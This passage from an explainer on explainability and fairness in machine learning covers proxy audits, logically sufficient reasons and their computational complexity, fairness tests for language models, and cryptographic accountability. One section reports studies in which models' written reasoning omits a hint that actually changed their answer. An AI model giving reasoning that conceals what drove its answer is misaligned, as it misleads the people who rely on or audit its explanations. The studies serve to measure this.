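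Conditional scores also treat exact duplicates equally, as the table showed. But when features are strongly correlated and not identical, their conditional scores can differ from one model to the next. Caraker and colleagues prove that the same impossibility applies to two such features if they have equal causal effects and symmetrical places in the causal graph.

### Attributions as a test for proxies

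Auditors also use attributions to look for proxies, features that stand in for a protected attribute. Unbroken employment can be a proxy for sex if women take more career breaks. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a licence, which is granted to anyone with unbroken employment, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women qualify.

The employment model and the licence model shortlist the same people, including 50% of the men and 30% of the women. An auditor who examines the employment model finds that unbroken employment gets all the credit, and reports it as a proxy. If the firm had trained the licence model instead, the same auditor would have found a score of zero for unbroken employment and might not have objected.

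Caraker and colleagues prove that if a proxy and another feature are collinear and about equally important, an audit of one trained model flags the proxy with a probability of about one half. The randomness comes from training, so two auditors who examine the same model with the same settings will get the same scores, apart from sampling error. A firm could exploit this by training several models and deploying the one with the lowest score for the proxy, without changing any decisions.

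Conditional scores are harder to evade in this way. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* notes that crediting features the model doesn't read can help reveal a proxy, as in redlining, where neighbourhood stands in for race in a lender's decisions. If the employment model rejects a woman, and the two features are now sex and unbroken employment, the marginal scores are 0 for sex and −0.4 for employment. The conditional scores are −0.05 and −0.35, because learning that the applicant is a woman lowers the expected output from 0.4 to 0.3.

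The −0.05 shows only that sex is associated with the model's decisions. It would be the same if the job required five unbroken years. The auditor needs to know the applicants' sex to calculate it, and could use that information to compare selection rates instead. The gap of 20 percentage points is there whichever feature the model uses.

The firm can still learn from a high attribution which input this particular model relies on. But if it then deletes unbroken employment from its data and retrains, it will probably get the licence model, with the same gap.

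## Explanations that are logically sufficient

Unlike an attribution, a sufficient reason shows which features were enough to settle a decision. In symbols, a set S is a sufficient reason for the decision f(x) if

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x), for every z,

where the features in S keep the applicant's values x and the rest take any values z. All the features together always form a sufficient reason, but an uninformative one, so researchers look for minimal ones.

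A contrastive reason is a set of features such that changing their values, while all other features stay the same, could alter the output. It is minimal if changing only some of those features could not.

Suppose a lender uses this rule:

approve if (income is high and debt is low) or there is a guarantor.

An applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor gets the loan. The only minimal sufficient reason is {income, debt}, because those two values together guarantee approval with or without a guarantor, and neither is enough alone. The two minimal contrastive reasons are {income} and {debt}, because either low income or high debt would have led to rejection.

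### How the two kinds of reason are related

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive reasons, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a list.

The proof is simple. If a sufficient reason shared no feature with some contrastive reason, changing the contrastive features could alter the output while the sufficient reason stayed fixed, which contradicts its sufficiency. Conversely, if a set of features isn't sufficient, some change to the features outside it alters the output, so those features include a contrastive reason that shares no feature with the set.

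| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| high income, low debt, no guarantor | approved | {income, debt} | {income}, {debt} |
| high income, low debt, guarantor | approved | {income, debt}, {guarantor} | {income, guarantor}, {debt, guarantor} |
| low income, high debt, no guarantor | rejected | {income, guarantor}, {debt, guarantor} | {guarantor}, {income, debt} |

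It follows that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. For the first applicant, the guarantor is not part of any minimal reason of either kind.

The contrastive reasons are probably more useful to the rejected applicant, who could find a guarantor, or both raise income and cut debt. They are also easier to check with black-box access, since an auditor can submit one altered application to confirm that a guarantor would have changed the decision. One query can also refute a sufficient reason, but to confirm it the auditor must try every combination of the other features or prove the claim from the model itself.

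### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual way to find a minimal sufficient reason is a deletion algorithm:

1. Fix every feature at the applicant's value.
2. Free one feature, keeping any already freed features free.
3. Ask a verifier whether the output can now change.
4. If it can, fix the feature again for good. If it can't, leave the feature free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every feature has had a turn.

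For the first applicant, freeing income could lead to a rejection, so income stays fixed, and debt stays fixed for the same reason. Freeing the guarantor can't change the output, so {income, debt} remains after three calls. One pass is enough because a feature that could change the output when few others were free can still change it when more are free.

If there are several minimal reasons, the order in which features are removed determines which one is found. For the applicant who also has a guarantor, removing income and debt first leaves {guarantor}, but removing the guarantor first leaves {income, debt}. Both reasons are minimal, but only {guarantor} is the smallest.

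With n features the algorithm makes n calls, so a 28 by 28 pixel image takes 784. Each call must check whether any combination of values for the free features changes the prediction. For a neural network, this is the same kind of search as in the fairness proofs, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reports that explaining a road-sign classifier this way took six and a half hours per image, or about 23 seconds for each of the 1,024 pixels.

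### How hard the problem is for each kind of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared decision trees, linear models and neural networks by how hard their explanations are to compute. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

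| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set is sufficient | fast | fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest contrastive reason | fast | fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

In plain terms:

- Fast means that the time grows only as a fixed power of the model's size.
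- NP-complete means that anyone can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.
- coNP-complete means that a single counterexample quickly disproves the claim, but nobody knows a method that always confirms a true claim quickly.
- Σ₂ᴾ-complete means that even checking one proposed answer is as hard as a coNP-complete problem, and there may be exponentially many to check.

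Strictly, the classes for the two "find" tasks apply to deciding whether a reason of at most a given size exists. For a single decision tree, the deletion algorithm finds a minimal reason quickly because each call is fast, but finding the smallest reason is hard.

Checking whether the fixed features guarantee a tree ensemble's vote is manageable if the ensemble has few trees. One can go through every combination of leaves, one from each tree, and see whether any that fits the fixed features produces a different vote. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, but 100 such trees give 10²⁰⁰. Making the trees smaller doesn't remove the difficulty in general if there are still many of them.

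Explanation becomes hard much sooner when linear models are combined, and checking sufficiency is already coNP-complete with two models. One model can test whether a weighted total is at least some target, and the other whether it is at most that target. Finding an input that passes both tests means choosing numbers that add up to exactly the target, which is an NP-complete problem.

These classes describe the worst cases. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) points out that it is often quicker to compute contrastive reasons and then find their smallest hitting set than to look for the smallest sufficient reason directly.

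### Weaker kinds of sufficiency

Requiring the decision to hold for every value of the other features is strict, and many methods use a weaker condition. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three kinds of sufficiency and show how hard it is to find the smallest reason of each kind for a neural network.

| Kind | What the other features do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
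| Baseline | take one fixed set of values | NP-complete |
| Robust | take any values in a stated range | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Probabilistic | take random values, and the decision must hold with at least a set probability | NPᴾᴾ-hard |

Checking whether a set is a baseline reason takes one run of the model, but the number of possible sets is still enormous. NPᴾᴾ-hard means, roughly, that checking even one set can require comparing the threshold with an exact probability over all combinations.

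A baseline reason can be short because of an arbitrary choice of baseline. If the lender's baseline is a person with low income, low debt and no guarantor, {income} is sufficient for the first applicant, because the baseline already includes low debt.

Finding a reason close to the smallest is also hard in the worst case. For a model with n features, it is Σ₂ᴾ-hard to find a robust reason guaranteed to be within a factor slightly below √n of the smallest, or about 100 for 10,000 features. For baseline and probabilistic reasons, it is NP-hard to guarantee even a factor slightly below n. That leaves almost no useful guarantee, because using all the features already gives a reason at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty one.

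### Working with a smaller network

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up the deletion algorithm by merging neurons that behave alike and bounding the resulting error. If a set of features is sufficient for the smaller network after allowing for this error, it is also sufficient for the original. If the check fails, the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original network. If the output changes there too, the feature being tested must stay fixed. Otherwise, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

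| Images | Average time, original network | Average time, merged neurons | Pixels in the reason at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits, 784 pixels | 208 seconds | 122 seconds | 409 and 204 (after 100 seconds) |
| everyday objects, 1,024 pixels | 1,838 seconds | 1,181 seconds | 449 and 308 (after 1,000 seconds) |
| road signs, 1,024 pixels | 23,504 seconds | 10,235 seconds | 502 and 231 (after 10,000 seconds) |

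In the last column, the first number is for the original network and the second for the merged one. The digit network had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. Anchors, a popular method that tests sufficiency by sampling, took about half a second per digit, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient.

The guarantee covers only small changes. Pixels outside the reason could vary by at most 0.01 in images of digits and road signs, and by 0.001 in images of everyday objects, where brightness usually runs from 0 to 1. A comparable guarantee for a loan decision might cover a 1% change in debt but not the addition of a guarantor.

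*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels in one step. It bounds how much each pixel could reduce the winning class's lead, and frees a group of pixels only if their bounds add up to no more than that lead. The bounds are added because pixels that can be freed separately can't always be freed together. Similarly, the lender still approves the applicant with high income, low debt and a guarantor if only income or only the guarantor varies, but not necessarily if both do. After freeing a group, FAME calculates tighter bounds and repeats.

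On a digit-recognition network with 840 hidden neurons, FAME found explanations of 122 pixels in 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 160 pixels in 57 seconds for the best earlier method. It was faster on all four networks tested, but its explanations were longer on one of them. On a deeper network with five convolutional layers, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME took about 32 minutes per image and freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels in one configuration and 241 in another. The better configuration still left 548 pixels in the average explanation, and many of these may be unnecessary because FAME's bounds are loose on deep networks.

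### Networks that give their own reasons

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* avoids the search by training a network to produce a reason along with each prediction. The network gives every feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features that reach 0.5 form the reason. During training, each input goes through the network a second time with the features outside the reason altered. Training penalises the network for changing its prediction and for giving long reasons.

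This works on much larger models. A 50-layer network for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, took about a ten-thousandth of a second to give reasons containing 0.46% of the pixels. Anchors took two minutes per image and selected 20% of the pixels. However, the network's accuracy fell by 4.7%, and a deliberate search found counterexamples to 19% of its reasons. Those reasons were not sufficient in the stated range, and the failure to find counterexamples to the other 81% doesn't prove that they were.

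### When a correct reason is too long

A sufficient reason can be correct but too long for anyone to understand, such as a list of 548 pixels. Similarly, a lender's model with 200 features could produce a reason with 90 conditions. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes excessive length as a common criticism of strict sufficient reasons, and probabilistic reasons as the field's response.

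Suppose 60% of the lender's applicants have high income, 90% have low debt and 50% have a guarantor, all independently of one another. The lender rejects high-income applicants only if they have high debt and no guarantor, which is true of 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of them. So {income} is a sufficient reason with probability 95%. It is half as long as {income, debt}, but one in twenty high-income applicants is still rejected. The 95% depends on the assumed population, as the selection rates in a fairness proof do.

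Adding a feature to a probabilistic reason can make it insufficient. Adding the fact that the applicant has no guarantor lowers the probability of approval from 95% to 90%, so {income} passes a 95% threshold and {income, guarantor} fails it. As a result, the deletion algorithm can keep a feature that isn't needed. If it tests income, debt and guarantor in that order, it keeps income and debt, frees the guarantor and stops at {income, debt}, although {income} is enough. A second pass would remove debt, but in other cases no single feature can be removed even though several could be removed together. According to Bassan and two co-authors, Marcelo Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

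*Unifying Formal Explanations* shows that the problem becomes easier for explanations of a whole model. A set of features is then sufficient if knowing them preserves the decision with high enough probability, averaged over everyone. Adding a feature can't make decisions harder to predict on average, although it can for a particular applicant. The deletion algorithm therefore finds a minimal set quickly for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network, provided that a fixed dataset represents the population. An auditor could use this set to see which features largely determine a lender's decisions, but it wouldn't explain why the lender rejected a particular applicant.

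Probabilistic reasons seem suitable for showing people roughly how a model behaves. A lender that must justify an individual decision is safer giving a short contrastive reason, where one exists, because it is exact and anyone with black-box access to the model can confirm it.

### Models simple enough to read

The lending rule fits in one sentence, so anyone can work out the reasons for every applicant's result without special software. But even readable models can suggest the wrong reason. Suppose the lender draws the rule as a decision tree that tests for a guarantor, then income, then debt. The first applicant's path is "no guarantor, high income, low debt", which wrongly implies that lacking a guarantor helped. The deletion algorithm removes the guarantor condition in three quick checks.

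Contrastive reasons are also easy to get from a tree. An algorithm can go through each leaf with the opposite decision, list the conditions on its path that the applicant doesn't meet, and keep only the minimal lists. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that this finds every minimal contrastive reason in polynomial time. For the first applicant, the two rejecting leaves give {income} and {debt}.

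Linear models are easy to explain for a different reason. One can find the smallest sufficient reason by fixing features one at a time, starting with the one that could do most to reverse the decision, until the remaining features couldn't reverse it even together. Barceló and colleagues found that neither type of model is easier to explain in every respect. The smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for linear models, but exact probabilities are easier to calculate for trees.

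Computational difficulty leaves out the human reader, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that it is the right definition of interpretability. A computer can quickly check a sufficient reason in a tree with 10,000 leaves, but nobody would want to read the tree. The depth of the tree matters more to an applicant, because a path with five questions always gives a sufficient reason of at most five conditions. A lender can limit the depth before training and then measure how much the limit reduces accuracy.

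## Fairness and explanation in language models

The models in earlier sections take a fixed list of features and return a score or a decision. A language model takes text and returns text, and people use the same model to write code, ask about symptoms and assess job applications.

Suppose the shortlisting firm gives each application to a language model and asks for comments. The reply might be three paragraphs that praise the applicant's experience and question a career break. The group criteria don't apply to this reply as it stands. Demographic parity compares rates of a decision, and the comments don't contain a decision. Equalized odds also needs a true outcome, but nobody has a record of what the correct comments would have been. Both criteria refer to a population, and the developer doesn't know who will use the model or what they will ask.

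*Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, makes a similar point about group metrics, which count how many members of each group receive each label. It instead examines whether embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, contain biased associations. Such associations are measurable, but a link between "programmer" and "he" doesn't show how the firm's women applicants will fare.

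### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that none of the standard fairness criteria carries over to a model with no particular purpose. The simplest criterion is to withhold the protected attribute. A firm can do this in a table by deleting a column, but text reveals sex or nationality through names, pronouns and hobbies, and language models are good at guessing these attributes from such clues. Deleting the clues can also ruin the text. For example, a story in which Alice found South America easy because she grew up in Portugal makes little sense without Portugal.

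The other criteria need a population, a distance between people or a causal model, and these vary from one use to the next. For example, no single distance suits both loan applications and medical questions. The attributes to ignore also change, since a lender should disregard an applicant's sex but a doctor often has to consider a patient's. A developer also can't ensure that a system is fair by joining fair parts, because two models that each meet a criterion may fail it when one feeds the other.

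Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that this is an argument rather than a theorem, despite the paper's title. Part of it applies to much simpler models, since no useful shortlisting rule meets demographic parity in every population. The firm can deal with this by specifying a population, but the developer of a general chatbot has no single population to specify.

An auditor can still check one defined use, and Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluations tied to particular uses. If the firm makes the language model answer yes or no to each application, each answer is a decision and the firm's applicants are the population, so the earlier formulas and sample sizes apply unchanged. For example, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, measured demographic parity gaps of 18 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B and 17 for Mistral-7B on a hiring dataset. Such an audit covers both the model and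 the firm's instructions to it, since rewording the instructions could change the decisions.

### Proofs about swapped words

Researchers can prove some fairness properties of small language models. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, turned American census records into sentences and trained models to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. They wanted to prove that swapping gender-related words, in any combination, would not change the prediction.

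Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20. Chen and colleagues work with the embeddings instead:

1. Train the embeddings so that related words, such as "male" and "female", lie very close together.
2. Take a sentence and let every number in its words' embeddings vary by up to ε.
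3. Find the largest ε for which a verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same.
4. Certify the sentence if all the related words lie within that distance of the originals.

Each certificate is a proof for only one sentence and one set of words. A model with 8 transformer blocks (the repeated layers of a language model) was certified on 90% of 50 sentences, while one with 10 blocks was certified on only 12%, although both predicted income correctly 88% of the time. The verifier never certifies a sentence wrongly, but it can fail to prove something true, so the larger model may be less fair or just harder to verify. Chen and colleagues left out BERT, a 2018 language model, because verifying it was intractable.

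The choice of which words count as gender-related matters as much as the proof. Chen and colleagues used the 50 tokens whose embeddings lay nearest to "male" or "female", so the certificate does not cover any gendered word that training failed to move close to those two. Step 1 also accounts for much of the result, because a model can hardly distinguish two words with almost identical embeddings. Like the rule that ignores sex, such a model may still favour men through their occupations or working hours.

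For larger models, a statistical bound is more realistic. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method by Isha Chaudhary and colleagues that bounds, with high confidence, the probability of an unbiased response to prompts that differ in the group they mention. The method uses a bias detector to classify responses as biased or unbiased, so the bound is only as reliable as the detector.

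### A guarantee for each token

COFT gives a different kind of guarantee for models from 7 billion parameters up to Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 47 billion. A language model writes one token at a time, after giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. COFT intervenes at each step:

1. Run the model on the prompt and on a copy in which neutral markers replace the sensitive words.
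2. Blend the two sets of probabilities.
3. Keep only the tokens whose probability reaches a threshold in both the blend and the masked version, and draw the next token from these.

Suppose the model is four times as likely to continue with "warm" as with "decisive" after reading that a candidate is a woman, but equally likely to continue with either word when the sensitive words are masked. If the masked version has a weight of 0.6 in the blend, the ratio falls from 4 to 4⁰·⁴, or about 1.7.

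To set the threshold, Fayyazi and colleagues use calibration texts in which the next token is known. Their theorem is

P(the reference token is among those kept) ≥ 1 − α,

where the reference token is the one that really comes next in the text. They mostly use α = 0.10. The theorem assumes that the calibration texts and new texts are exchangeable, meaning that they could have arrived in any order with the same probability. This would fail if, for instance, the firm calibrated on encyclopedia articles and then used the model on job applications. The probability is also an average over all texts, so it could be lower for texts about a particular group.

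COFT's guarantee covers one token at a time. Adding up the permitted errors gives a bound for a whole answer, but at 10% per token this bound reaches 100% at ten tokens and is useless from then on. To keep the total at 5% over 256 tokens, the permitted error per token, α, would have to be about 0.0002. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases where no token reaches the threshold and COFT takes the most likely one in the blend.

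The theorem limits how often the filter removes the reference token, but it does not limit bias. A filter that kept every token would meet this limit and leave the output unchanged. Experiments give better evidence that COFT reduces bias. With LLaMA-2-13B, the hiring gap fell from 18 points to 12, and the rate of biased answers on a standard set of questions fell from 27% to 14%. Generating text took about 10% longer. COFT can mask only the sensitive words that someone lists or software detects, so it may miss indirect clues such as a women's college or a career break.

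### Changing only the person described

Anyone with black-box access can send a model two prompts that differ only in the person described and compare the answers. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using a framework called CAFFE. They took 1,508 stereotypes from an existing dataset and reduced each to a topic (such as emotional sensitivity) and two groups (such as gay men and straight men). GPT-4o mini then wrote 12 pairs of prompts per stereotype for each of three tasks, for a total of 54,288 pairs.

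CAFFE gives each pair of answers a similarity score and fails the pair if the score is below 0.9.

| Share of pairs that failed | Answering questions | Judging sentiment | Detecting toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 87% | 99% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 92% | 99% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | 92% | 98% |

These figures depend heavily on how one measures similarity. In an earlier comparison on 10,858 pairs, 75% of GPT-4o mini's answers failed under a measure based on which words tend to occur together, but at most about 6% failed at the same threshold under one based on BERT's embeddings. Parziale and colleagues chose the measure that produced the most failures, but they had no independent record of which answers were unfair, so the higher count doesn't show that this measure detects unfairness better. A tester would also have to allow for chance differences, because a model that chooses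 its words partly at random can give two different answers to the same prompt.

A more basic objection is that some questions deserve different answers for different groups. One of CAFFE's examples pairs a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men with the same question about straight men. A good answer to the first might discuss homophobia, and a model that gave the same answer to both would be worse. Parziale and colleagues accept that some differences are appropriate and leave the final judgement to a human tester.

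### Deciding which answers should match

Demir and colleagues address this objection by labelling each pair of prompts before testing. They built 2,582 pairs that differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male).

| Label | Pairs | Example | What the answers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 (67%) | cooking instructions | give the same advice in the same tone |
| Dependent | 379 (15%) | notable female or male filmmakers | differ |
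| Agnostic | 466 (18%) | advice before a blind date | either |

A test that required matching answers every time would therefore penalise good answers to at least 15% of these pairs. A language model assigned the labels, following a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels involve contestable moral judgements. Choosing the distance measure for individual fairness also involves such judgements.

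For an invariant pair of prompts x and x′, they require

P(H(T) = h | x) ≈ P(H(T) = h | x′), for every h,

where T is the text of the response and H(T) stands for its advice, assumptions, supporting information and tone. The definition is clear enough, but nobody has a general formula for H, so a computer can't check it directly. Demir and colleagues use a reward model, which scores the quality of responses, as a substitute in training. For testing, they use three language models as judges. The reward model turned out to be biased itself. Given identical responses, it preferred the prompt about a white person in 69% of comparisons by race, and the prompt about a man in 74% of comparisons by gender. The judges see one response at a time and have to imagine the other prompt, so they don't compare the two answers directly.

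The experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters. Ordinary training with the reward model made its answers more helpful but increased the differences between groups. The best alternative swapped the gender or race words in one set of answers, scored both sets under the same prompt, and penalised any gap between the two average scores. It earned the highest marks from the judges and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but no method prevented the differences from growing.

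Another method made the model's next-token probabilities similar for both prompts. It did well on tests with fixed choices but much worse on open-ended answers. So if the firm audits only the model's yes-or-no decisions, it can't assume that the model's written feedback to applicants is fair.

### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This looks like the explanation that a rejected applicant wants, and it is easier to read than an attribution. But the reasoning can omit something that determined the answer. Researchers check for this by planting an influence:

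1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Find the share of these in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

That share is the faithfulness rate. In a 2025 study, Anthropic found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

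The rate also varied with the hint and the method of judging. Young mainly used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| the model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
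| a Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% | 97% |
| an answer key appears in the question's metadata | 70% | 60% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79% | 88% |
| all hints | 70% | 83% |

The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning then gives other grounds for the answer. This probably explains much of the gap between 54% and 97%. Some answers may also have changed by chance. Only 650 of 5,976 answers changed with the hint about an earlier conversation, and if some of those would have changed anyway, the hint had no influence on them that the reasoning could have mentioned.

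Rates from different studies are hard to compare. Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. The rise from Anthropic's 2025 figures therefore doesn't show that models have become more faithful.

Which text people see also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. In 55% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. In 32% they appeared in both, and in 12% they appeared in neither. An applicant who receives only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

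An auditor could run the same test on the firm's shortlist by changing a man's name to a woman's and selecting the cases where the decision changes. If the reasoning for those cases mentions only experience, it has left out a factor that affected the decision. A good result would apply only to the influences the auditor thought to test.

### Letting a solver decide

A more reliable approach is to use the language model only to translate the rules and facts of a case into logical formulas, and have a solver work out the decision. *ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) applies this to insurance claims. A language model translates the terms of a policy once, and experts can correct the result. For each claim, a smaller model extracts the facts and a theorem prover determines whether the policy covers the claim. With corrected rules, the system scored more than 10 percentage points higher than a larger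 model that decided claims directly.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record. It marks each condition as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy for missing data, or unknown. One solver then decides eligibility, and another finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision, called a smallest contrastive reason. For example, if a trial accepts only patients with stage IV cancer, the patient's current stage may be the reason for rejection.

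The guarantee is that the decision follows from the formal criteria and facts, and that changing the listed conditions would reverse it. Systems that reason only in text offer no such guarantee. When the researchers edited patients' records to remove the reasons that several of these systems had given for rejecting the patients, the systems reversed their decisions in only 27% to 65% of cases. These rates are approximate, because a clinician who checked a sample of the edits found about 80% of them valid.

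VERDICT was also more accurate than the text-only systems on both sets of test cases. Using a solver is not enough to achieve this, since another solver-based system did worse than the best text-only one in the test with GPT-5-mini. In that test, VERDICT disagreed with the official judgement on 59 of 363 pairs of patients and trials:

| Source of disagreement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| missing information filled in differently | 31 |
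| official judgement looser than strict eligibility | 14 |
| mistranslated criteria or records | 10 |
| criteria that a patient's record can't settle | 3 |
| incomplete description of the trial | 1 |

The proof doesn't show that the language model's translation is correct. If a trial excludes patients whose kidney function is below a limit and the language model writes "above", the solver's proof will be valid, but the wrong patients will qualify. Mistranslation affected 10 of the 363 decisions, or 2.8%, but the patient records were synthetic, and real hospital notes are longer and messier. Missing information caused three times as many disagreements, though VERDICT lists its assumptions, so a clinician can overrule it.

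A language model also turns the solver's result back into prose for the clinician, and that step is not proven correct either. The clinician can check the prose against the formal conditions, each of which is linked to its source passage.

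## Accountability as records, proofs and blame

VERDICT can show which condition kept a patient out of a trial, but somebody still has to answer for the decision if it was wrong. Several writers on AI have adopted Bovens's definition of accountability, from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

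For the shortlisting firm, the forum might be a court, a regulator or a newspaper. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For instance, an ombudsman often can't impose a penalty but can expose mismanagement, and parliament can then put pressure on a minister. Transparency alone isn't accountability, since a firm can publish its code without anyone having the job of examining it.

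Mathematics can help with some parts of this definition much more than with others.

| Part of the definition | What mathematics can supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| an actor | a digital signature that ties a decision to a firm | who answers when several firms took part |
| explaining and justifying conduct | a record that nobody can alter unnoticed | whether the reasons are good ones |
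| questions from the forum | proofs about a model that stays secret | who has the right to ask |
| judgement | a check against a specification | which specification to use |
| consequences | almost nothing | fines, court orders, resignations |

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found no shared way to measure it. One could at least count how often the accountability process is completed. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, models this process as a chain of states with a probability for each step, from a request for an explanation through debate and judgement to a sanction and a change to the system. Suppose a regulator gets answers to half of its requests, reaches a judgement in half of those cases, and imposes a sanction after a fifth of its judgements. Then 5% of requests end in a sanction, which could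 mean that the regulator is weak or that most of the firms had behaved well.

### One rule for everyone

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, begin with a modest demand that a formula can express almost completely. They call it procedural regularity, and it has four parts:

- The same rule produced every decision.
- The decision-maker fixed and recorded the rule before knowing whom it would affect.
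- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- If chance plays a part, no interested party controls the random choices.

In symbols, the decision about each applicant i is

dᵢ = f(xᵢ, rᵢ),

where xᵢ is the application, rᵢ is a random input that the firm can't control, and f is a single rule that the firm fixed before it saw any of the applications.

Publishing the code wouldn't establish this. A rejected applicant could still wonder whether the firm had used that code or a manager had intervened. Publication also gives away trade secrets and helps people game the rule, which matters a great deal if the rule decides whose tax return to audit.

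Random choices make accountability harder. The United States grants about 50,000 visas a year through a lottery that puts applicants in a random order. A corrupt official could run the program repeatedly until a friend came near the top, and the final list would look as random as any other. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues recommend computing all the random choices from a single starting number, a seed. Several parties who distrust one another can produce the seed together. Each seals a number, and once all the numbers are sealed, the parties reveal and combine them. The seed is unpredictable as long as at least one party chose at random, and anyone can later rerun the lottery with it and get the same list.

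Procedural regularity is a weak kind of fairness, because a firm can satisfy all four parts with a rule, fixed in advance, that rejects every woman. Kroll and colleagues accept this and treat regularity as a minimum to which one can add proofs of other properties, such as that changing a person's gender would not change their credit score.

### Sealing a secret model

A firm can publish a commitment to show that it fixed its model in advance, without revealing the model. The commitment works like a sealed envelope, because outsiders can't read the contents and the firm can't change them later.

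A small example shows how one can also check calculations on the contents. Suppose a model gives applicants 3 points for each year of experience and 2 for each qualification, and these two weights are secret. The firm picks two random numbers, 5 and 7, and keeps them secret too. Working with remainders after division by 23, it publishes

- 2³ × 3⁵, which leaves 12, to commit to the weight 3, and
- 2² × 3⁷, which leaves 8, to commit to the weight 2.

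An applicant with one year of experience and two qualifications scores 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. To prove this, the firm reveals the score and the same combination of its random numbers, 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The applicant combines the published numbers in the corresponding way, 12 × 8² = 768, which leaves a remainder of 9, and checks that 2⁷ × 3¹⁹ leaves the same remainder. The results match because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so combining the published numbers also combines the weights and random numbers used as exponents.

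With a number as small as 23, anyone could cheat. Real systems use numbers so large that, to open its commitment with a different weight, the firm would have to solve a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly on ordinary computers.

The example also leaks information, because two applicants who compared their scores could usually work out both weights. A full zero-knowledge proof avoids this by establishing only that the hidden score is above or below the threshold. (Someone who collects enough decisions can still learn a lot about the model, as with any black-box access.)

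### From the audit to each decision

With these tools, a firm could establish procedural regularity and a fairness property for a secret model as follows:

1. Before applications open, the firm publishes a commitment to its model.
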